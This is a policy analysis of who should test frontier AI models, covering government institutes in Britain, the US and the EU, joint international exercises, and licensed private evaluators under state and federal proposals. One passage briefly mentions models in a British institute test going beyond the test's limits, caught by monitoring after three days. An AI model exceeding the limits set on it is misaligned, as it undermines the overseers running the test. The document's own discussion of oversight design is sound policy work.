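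The FAA took several attempts to return the job to Boeing. It tried in 2023, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that officials had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026). From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). FAA (2026) reports that their inspections produced comparable findings over eight months, and Boeing has issued all the routine certificates for both aircraft since 20 July 2026.

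Having Boeing and the FAA take turns was a sensible trial, because if Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems than the FAA's staff found on similar aircraft. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so the trial is weaker evidence of how strict Boeing's employees will be after a few years without incidents. The FAA says it will keep inspecting the production line and can now spend more time on the earlier stages, where it could have caught the missing bolts. The inspector general is now auditing how well the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, a report on the German trade site airliners.de.

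### What a supervisor must be able to do itself

Supervision needs fewer public staff than direct testing. Supporters often argue that it also needs less public expertise, but a supervisor who reads only a fraction of the work has to know which fraction matters, and this may take more skill than carrying out a standard test. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing, so the FAA could not reproduce all of Boeing's work. MCAS got through certification partly because FAA engineers did not know enough about one change to ask the right questions.

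A supervisor also has to be able to repeat some of the work. The PCAOB can criticise an audit because its inspectors know how to do one, and reviewing the paperwork might be enough there, since auditors have to record their evidence. The authorities that supervised notified bodies, however, needed somebody to open an implant. In AI, a supervisor could learn from an evaluator's report that it had set a small token budget, but would have to try better prompts itself to find out whether they would have drawn out a dangerous ability.

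In both audit and AI, this expertise usually comes from the industry, so barring everyone who has worked there would leave the supervisor without the knowledge it needs. The supervisor can instead keep former industry staff off cases involving their old employers, and publish when it has done so. Kramer complains that neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether former EY staff stayed out of decisions about EY's latest report.

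Punishment is only credible if the supervisor can manage without the inspector it punishes. The FAA could stop Boeing from signing certificates because its own staff could sign them instead. After prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen over the Enron documents in 2002, its clients left and the firm collapsed, which reduced the Big Five audit firms to four. Closing another would leave many large companies with little choice of auditor, so regulators mostly rely on fines and published criticism. The fines have been small for firms of this size. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts $83.0 million in penalties from January 2022 to July 2025, which was 76% of all the penalties the PCAOB had imposed on auditors in its 23-year history.

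The saving from supervision therefore depends heavily on how many things need inspecting. Suppose a proper evaluation of an AI model takes 20 specialists one month, so one team can do 12 a year. If developers release 12 models a year, a government that tests every one needs 20 people. A supervisor that repeats a quarter of the evaluations has only three months of work for them but still needs all 20, because an expert on hacking can't stand in for an expert on viruses. If developers release 1,200 models a year, testing them all takes 2,000 people and repeating a quarter takes 500.

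Boiler inspection resembles the larger case because there are huge numbers of similar boilers and an agreed code. Frontier AI is closer to the smaller case because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A government could avoid employing all 20 specialists by sharing them with another country, or by hiring a second private evaluator for the re-checks, as researchers in Gujarat did when they used engineering colleges. It would still need a few people who could tell which evaluator was right when two disagreed. If it employed all 20, they would have nine months of the year free to test models themselves.

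## Government evaluation of AI models

Britain's public AI institute already employs the kind of specialists needed to supervise private evaluators, and they mostly test models. The United States also has a public testing centre, with about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The European Commission started later than both, but it is the only one of the three that can legally force a developer to give testers access to a model.

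| | UK AISI | CAISSI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Access in practice | Developers lend models, some of them unreleased | Developers lend models under agreements, often with safeguards reduced or removed | It can require access, on pain of a fine |
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget, with about €9 million for one set of outside contracts |
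| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with recent departures and no permanent head | More than 125 in its AI Office in 2025, many with other duties |
| Pay | Allowances on top of civil service rates | Federal pay scales | EU pay scales |
| Outside help | Private firms and non-profits since 2023 | Evaluators from other agencies | Contractors and appointed experts |
| Publication | Reports on named models | Stopped in 2026 | Too early to judge |

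### Britain's institute

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. When its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the department responsible had one full-time researcher on frontier AI, so the taskforce drew on the expertise of private groups while it recruited. Its early partners included ARC Evals (the team that became METR), the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. Faculty, which now leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic, has also worked for the institute.

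Britain hired its own people to evaluate AI, some of them from developers, while private groups continued their evaluations. This differed from its takeover of London's fire brigade.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well below what a frontier developer can pay.

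The institute's 2026 work is good evidence that public employees can test frontier models well. They tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks so hard that no earlier model had finished one. Their study of token budgets also contributed to testing methods. They wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations that METR and others now use. When their own July test let models go beyond its limits, their monitoring detected the problem, though it took three days.

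That record is strongest in hacking, where success is easy to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. He said nobody yet has a standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Outsiders know much less about the institute's work on biological weapons, where publishing a good test could be dangerous.

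All of this depended on developers' cooperation. Anthropic chose to give the institute a checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and no British law required it to.

### The American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers and had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

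In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and refocused it on national security and American competitiveness. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)'s access to AI models improved in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities. Developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could join the tests, some of which could take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased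 models.

Forty evaluations is a lot for a body of this size, but one evaluation could mean a week of careful work or an afternoon with a standard question set. Outsiders can't tell which the centre did unless it publishes its reports.

The centre then stopped publishing its reports. Merve Hickok, who runs the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the administration had reportedly asked for this within days of a presidential order on AI in early June. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had not resumed publishing them.

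It also found that the centre lacked stable leadership. The centre got a new director in April, but the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce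 Department.

In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Because the arrangement is informal, there may be no record of who asked for a change to a report, or on what authority, if somebody in the White House does ask for one.

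### Thirty days with a model

The order that Hickok criticised is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had cancelled a ceremony for an earlier version on 21 May because he feared the order would slow American companies down. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, and Trump reduced this limit to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

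The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the text. The process that it sets out works like this:

1. Federal agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides.
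3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the text come before the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Partners may get the model weeks before the public does, so the government could have more than a month before public release.

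Developers can decline at every stage, and the order expressly does not authorise a licence or any other compulsory clearance. The White House said on the day of the order that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not be covered.

The order complicated the role of the Commerce Department's testing centre, which NIST had described in May as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. A month later, the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the new process and had them consult Commerce through NIST. According to BGR, the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which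 organisation should do the technical work.

The same analysis lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. Thirty days is probably enough to run an existing hacking test, but much too short to build a new one when a model does something unexpected.

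### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. On 4 August officials went through it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

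There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. The government can publish the speed of a crash test because a carmaker that designs for it builds a stronger car, but a developer that trains a model on a leaked hacking test may improve only the model's score. Hickok accepts that classification also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But neither reason applies to a list of participating companies or the scheme's legal basis.

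Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and on 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive is in effect choosing which companies may release their products, without oversight by Congress or outside experts.

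In September the requester and the government agreed to narrow a request for records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. The narrowed request covered the framework itself, the papers that identified the trusted partners, any record of the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

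The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. One of the government's grounds for withholding it is Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information. Yet a White House spokesman had earlier defended withholding it by saying that an unclassified document need not go to everyone, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. A few passages may be classified, in which case the government would normally release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate anything out.

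Without the text, outsiders can't check how voluntary the framework is. The government had already shown developers that it had other ways to stop a release. According to Forlini, in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would surely remember that. Export controls can block a sale, but they don't give evaluators a right to examine the model, and they come without published criteria for what a developer must fix.

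### The Commission's powers and contracts

The European Union set out its powers in a law, the AI Act. The Act's rules for new general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can first demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which in the Act means roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert. The Commission can require access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use it) or by further technical means, including the source code. A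 developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

These powers are much stronger than anything UK AISI or CAISI has, but they don't create an approval system. A developer must notify the Commission about any model trained above a certain scale, but doesn't have to wait for a test before releasing it.

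The Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must be competent and independent of any company that provides AI. METR might meet the independence requirement more easily than a commercial firm such as Irregular because it takes no fees from developers, though it relies on them for free tokens.

The Commission uses contracts for more routine help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided into six lots. Five covered types of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The average lot, €1.5 million, would pay for a small specialist team but not a laboratory.

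Contracting out for expertise makes sense for the Commission because it hires most of its technical staff on fixed EU pay scales and may need a virus expert only a few times a year. Like NHTSA, it still needs enough in-house experts to supervise the contractors. The Commission's enforcement powers were four months old at the start of December, too new to show how a developer behaves when the Commission insists on access. A developer might be less frank with an examiner that can fine it than with UK AISI, which has no power to fine.

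### Who ran the models in the joint tests

Governments have also tested AI models together. Ten members of an international network of AI institutes, including the British and American institutes and the European Commission's AI Office, took part in three published exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents.

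Adan and colleagues traced what each member did and found that in every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language tests, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide that other members used to label the answers, and led the analysis.

Among the others, Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations on them in the third. The published records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Canada translated and labelled material in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analysis for those languages, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. National wealth therefore can't fully explain who ran tests, though the records don't show whether Canada wanted a larger role.

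Members that did not control the scoring tools were sometimes best placed to see where those tools failed. In the third exercise, an automated judge scored the models' behaviour and was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya's tasks were scored with tools that others had built.

Through the exercises, members covered tasks and languages that no single institute would have covered. The exercises do less to help a small country build its own testing capacity, because the country keeps the experience when an exercise ends but may lack the computers or model access to repeat the test. The network has also lost some momentum. The United States stayed out of the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it.

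### Secrets and compulsory access

Supporters of government laboratories argue that some tests require classified knowledge, that only a government can insist on access, and that public testers have a duty to the public and no client to please. This argument holds only if governments can hire people who can do the work.

A small but important set of tests requires classified knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to recognise correct answers, which are secret. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

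Private contractors' staff can hold security clearances. Contractors run American nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, where their staff handle some of the country's most closely guarded secrets. A contractor can therefore supply the cleared people and secure rooms that classified tests need, but the government must decide what to test. Much useful testing needs no secrets, as UK AISI's published hacking tests show.

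Secret testing also has drawbacks. Hickok warns that even a model's developers may not learn how it scored if they lack clearances, which would make flaws hard to fix. The Congressional Research Service says that a government holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves.

A government can pass a law that compels AI companies to give testers access to their models, but Britain and the United States have not done so. UK AISI and CAISI depend on invitations from companies, much as METR does. New York State's new testing programme also operates without such a law. Governor Kathy Hochul started it at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. It can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it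 won't see a model before its release.

Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make access compulsory at the federal level. Before first releasing one of their most powerful models, and again before deploying a substantially changed version, developers would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would look for help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, and would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. (Other bills would have CAISSI license private evaluators.)

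But a government can also use compulsory access on behalf of private testers. The Commission can send in outside experts with the same legal backing as its own staff. Compulsory access is a strong argument for a public authority that can order a test, but it has little bearing on who should employ the testers.

### Ministers as clients

Public testers have an advantage over commercial evaluators because they do not need developers to rehire them, but they answer to politicians, who may care a great deal about a particular company.

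A government's other dealings with AI companies can complicate its evaluation of their models. The US government was a customer of Anthropic and quarrelled with it over whether the military could use its Claude model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that the label violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. The government could still appeal, and a second case was pending in Washington, where the judges had refused to suspend the label in the meantime.

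None of this proves that anyone altered a test of an Anthropic model. But a government that buys from a company, sues or punishes it, and tests its products has more than one reason to want a particular result. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the new process against companies such as Anthropic. Critics of CAISI's move towards the White House fear instead that officials will go easy on the industry. An examiner under political control could target some companies and go easy on others.

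Political control can also affect what gets tested. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, ministers announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, similarly thinks that Washington's treatment of model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, but public testers can still neglect a subject, as private ones can, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

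Government evaluators' duty to the public should at least include publishing their findings. UK AISI has published detailed reports on named models, including the limits of its own tests. CAISI used to publish as well. In September 2025, it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, a conclusion unlikely to bother American officials. Since CAISI stopped publishing, METR has told Americans more about their own companies' models than CAISI has, even though METR had to negotiate with those companies over what it could print. The duty to publish evidently needs to be backed by something such as a law that sets publication dates and lists the grounds for withholding information.

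The Associated Press quotes Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who wonders what government testing is for if the largest companies are also hiring outside evaluators, as they promised in the White House accord. One use would be for public testers to repeat some of the private evaluations and report where the results differ, though CAISSI can't report differences while it publishes nothing.

### Finding the staff

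Starting in 2023, the British government went from one researcher to a working laboratory in about a year, which shows that governments can hire in this field. Doing so took money, special pay and the prime minister's support. The work may also attract researchers, since few other employers let them test unreleased models from several companies.

The American centre has had a harder time. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and the centre's $10 million budget leaves little room to hire even at that level. Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including pensions, offices and security checks (an invented figure). A team of 20 would cost $6 million. The remaining $4 million would have to cover managers, support staff and all the computing, and large token budgets are expensive.

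Money alone would not be enough to recruit researchers. A researcher who can work for a developer or for METR has little reason to join a centre that has lost two directors in a year and can't publish what its staff find. Agencies such as the NSA have more money and plenty of hackers with security clearances, but examining an AI model's reasoning or its knowledge of biology takes different specialists, and the NSA would have to compete for them too.

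A shortage of testers would have more serious consequences under Gottheimer's bill, because a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish the review on time.

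## Licensed and mandatory private evaluators for AI

A government that cannot hire enough testers could license private ones and require developers to use them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a broader version of this for AI in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, licensed private bodies would write most of the rules as well as check that companies followed them.

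### Regulatory markets

A regulatory market would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as the highest accident rate it will accept from self-driving cars, and leaves the methods open.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, devise rules and tests for achieving that outcome and apply for a licence.
3. Every company in the industry must sign up with a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its rules, but can choose which one.
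4. The government watches the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to produce better methods than officials would, since a regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents will attract clients. But a regulator that tolerates more accidents would also attract clients, so the scheme depends on the government withdrawing the licences of such regulators.

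This could work for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough that a government might notice within a year or so if one regulator's clients crashed twice as often as another's. But if the outcome is that no model helps anyone make a biological weapon, every regulator will have a perfect record until the first attack. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to do without.

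### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues give private auditors the narrower job of checking a developer against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They want both non-profit and commercial auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for "technical expertise, capacity, and agility".

The argument about capacity is more plausible for the United States than for Britain, which quickly built a good laboratory. Private auditors would also hire from the same small pool of specialists as governments. They could pay more, but that would not immediately enlarge the pool.

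Speed matters because an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine slow-changing things, such as a company's governance, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day. Like the insurers' crash-test institute, which adjusted its tests quickly, a private auditor can probably adjust such a system faster than an agency that has to consult the public first.

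Private auditors could also spread power more widely, since a president would find it harder to pressure several evaluators with separate incomes than one public agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two US Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have the agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work themselves. This would reduce politicians' influence over individual tests but not remove it, because whoever controls the overseeing agency could still decide which auditors keep their licences.

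### Capture, shopping and weak supervision

Developers may gain influence over the rules that their evaluators must follow, which economists call regulatory capture. California's new law on evaluators requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These companies would all benefit from cheap, undemanding audits. However, the state could hardly write sensible standards without engineers, and rivals may expose each other's self-serving arguments.

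*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group behind fathomai, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those converging on independent verification. Developers may support it because they want credible tests, or because they expect a comfortable relationship with evaluators they choose themselves. If they also supported a bill that took that choice away, the second reason would be less likely.

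Developers can also choose lenient evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws, notes that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would standardise those contracts, make evaluators disclose their financial ties, and impose a waiting period on staff who move between developers and evaluators. Standard terms would stop a developer from demanding a veto over the report, but not from hiring a different evaluator the next year. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators.

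A supervisor of private evaluators may be too weak to catch bad work. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate by the state's Government Operations Agency that a proposed scheme to enrol AI auditors and take complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the budget of the federal testing centre, and it would not cover repeating any tests.

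More money would not completely solve the problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that broader evaluations, such as those of several AI agents working together, introduce more sources of variation. A licensing body can check an evaluator's qualifications and conflict-of-interest policy, but it often has no agreed right answer to compare with the evaluator's findings.

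Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with requirements that officials can already verify, such as expertise and quality control, and adding others as researchers validate more methods. They would license an evaluator only for specified kinds of work, so an expert on classroom AI tutors could not judge a model's hacking ability. They also want to borrow proficiency tests from forensic science, in which examiners get simulated cases mixed in with real ones without knowing which are which. These tests are harder to arrange for frontier models than for fingerprints, because an evaluator would probably notice an unfamiliar model that no developer had announced.

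### Licences without a duty, and a duty without licences

California came close to adopting a voluntary regulatory market. Under an early draft of its bill SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Each body would have written its own safety requirements and certified models that met them. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

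That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the easiest certificate to get. Legislators eventually dropped the certificates, the presumption, and a later plan for a state standards commission. Under the final law, a court may treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant, but not conclusive.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 creates a voluntary licensing scheme. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods, and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misleading the state or lapses in cybersecurity. Developers may pay an IVO at market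 rates, so long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result of the assessment.

Each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. It may redact secrets but must describe what it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These reports would help outsiders judge the evaluators, but they need not contain anything about the models the evaluators have tested.

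A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and, according to CIO Dive, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must register by 2029. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a smaller pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. A company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits, which gives it more reason to volunteer than California's law does. Ohio legislators have also proposed a voluntary licence, while Virginia has only ordered a study.

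Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to buy an audit every year. It passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting and publishing the results, though it exempts some information from public-records requests. The state can seek civil penalties for violations, but individuals cannot sue under the Act.

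| Measure | What developers must do | What evaluators must do | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nothing | Apply if they want to become IVOs, then report yearly | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing | Register by 2029 | The same agency runs the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nothing | Apply for one of up to five places in a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
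| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers buy an audit every year from 2028 | Be competent and financially independent | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Signatories use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Be adequately qualified | No licensing body; the developer appoints them |

A developer could combine the two states' systems by hiring a California IVO for its Illinois audit. But California has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, and the Illinois audit requirement starts that same month, so the first audits may begin before California has designated any IVOs.

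Law firms also differ on what the Illinois auditor must examine. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering only the section of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. McDermott and Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the whole Act. The narrower reading could leave out duties such as reporting serious incidents.

On either reading, the developer writes much of what the auditor will check it against. The text on the Illinois General Assembly website requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. A company could therefore pass its audit by promising very little, or fail by missing one of the demanding tests it promised. The law specifies subjects that every framework must cover, but a developer can cover a subject without committing to much. Brundage and colleagues avoid part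 of this problem by having auditors also compare a company with best practice in its industry.

California may still add its own requirement. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the leading developers, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

### The European code's exceptions

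The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require outside audits of how developers evaluate their models (Fortune, 2026). The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories agree that qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test the model. The code does not require outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories should give some outside evaluators free access to the model, unless that model counts as similarly safe.

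The exception for a failed search is sensible while so few people can do the work, but a developer could exploit it by offering a short deadline and poor access, then reporting that no good evaluator had applied. The Commission would need to look at the terms of the offer as well as the result. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but can try to show its compliance in another way.

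Evaluators with free access still need money to pay their staff. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common fund to support independent assessments. A separate organisation would manage the fund, which would reduce antitrust worries about competitors pooling money. Assessors would need a track record of attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and good security of their own. The proposal also calls for professional rules and for a second person to check important work, since an assessor with a secure income can still be careless.

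### The federal proposals

Congress has considered two proposals to license private AI evaluators and make their use mandatory. Neither had become law when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed them in October 2026.

| | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Discussion draft, released in June | Bill introduced in July |
| Companies covered | Developers of frontier models | Very large frontier developers |
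| How often | Twice a year | Twice a year |
| Who licenses the evaluators | CAISSI, then called CAISI | The Commerce Department |
| Protection of evaluators from lawsuits | Immunity except for wilful misconduct | None that Kalkar and colleagues list |
| Effect on state laws | Would override some of them | None that Kalkar and colleagues list |

Whether the Commerce Department or CAISI licenses evaluators makes less difference than it seems, because CAISI is part of the department. Either way, the department would have few specialists to check the evaluators' work, though half a dozen developers would need only about 12 audits a year.

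The immunity clause in the Great American Act deserves more attention than the audit interval because it reduces the total penalty for a bad report. Suppose an evaluator carelessly skips a test and passes a model that someone then uses to shut down a hospital. The evaluator might lose its licence and reputation, but the hospital could not sue it, because carelessness is not wilful misconduct.

Without any protection from liability, however, a non-profit with a few dozen staff could go bankrupt over one disaster, even if its work had been good. Sensible evaluators might refuse to test the most dangerous models, and their insurers might require them to refuse. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has suggested that independent evaluation may depend on both exposing auditors to liability and protecting researchers from it. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting only auditors who follow established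 best practice. This is a better rule than general immunity because it keeps careless evaluators at risk. Its drawback is that the field has hardly any established best practice, so courts would have to decide what qualifies.

An evaluation's findings also need to have consequences. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it would also leave many accurate findings with no legal effect, such as a finding that a model reliably helps with frauds costing $100 million.

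### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The laws in Illinois and California leave the developer free to choose its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to take that choice away through a federal clearinghouse, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. Its main steps are these:

1. Congress creates the clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of auditing firms.
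2. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits the firms that meet them.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse, acting as a neutral intermediary, assigns an auditor to each audit.

This resembles Senator Franken's plan for credit ratings, under which issuers would still have paid for ratings but no longer chosen the agency. Because the clearinghouse would accredit auditors before assigning them, a developer could not object that its auditor was unqualified. Funding new auditing firms should also help, since assignment makes little difference if only one firm can do the audit.

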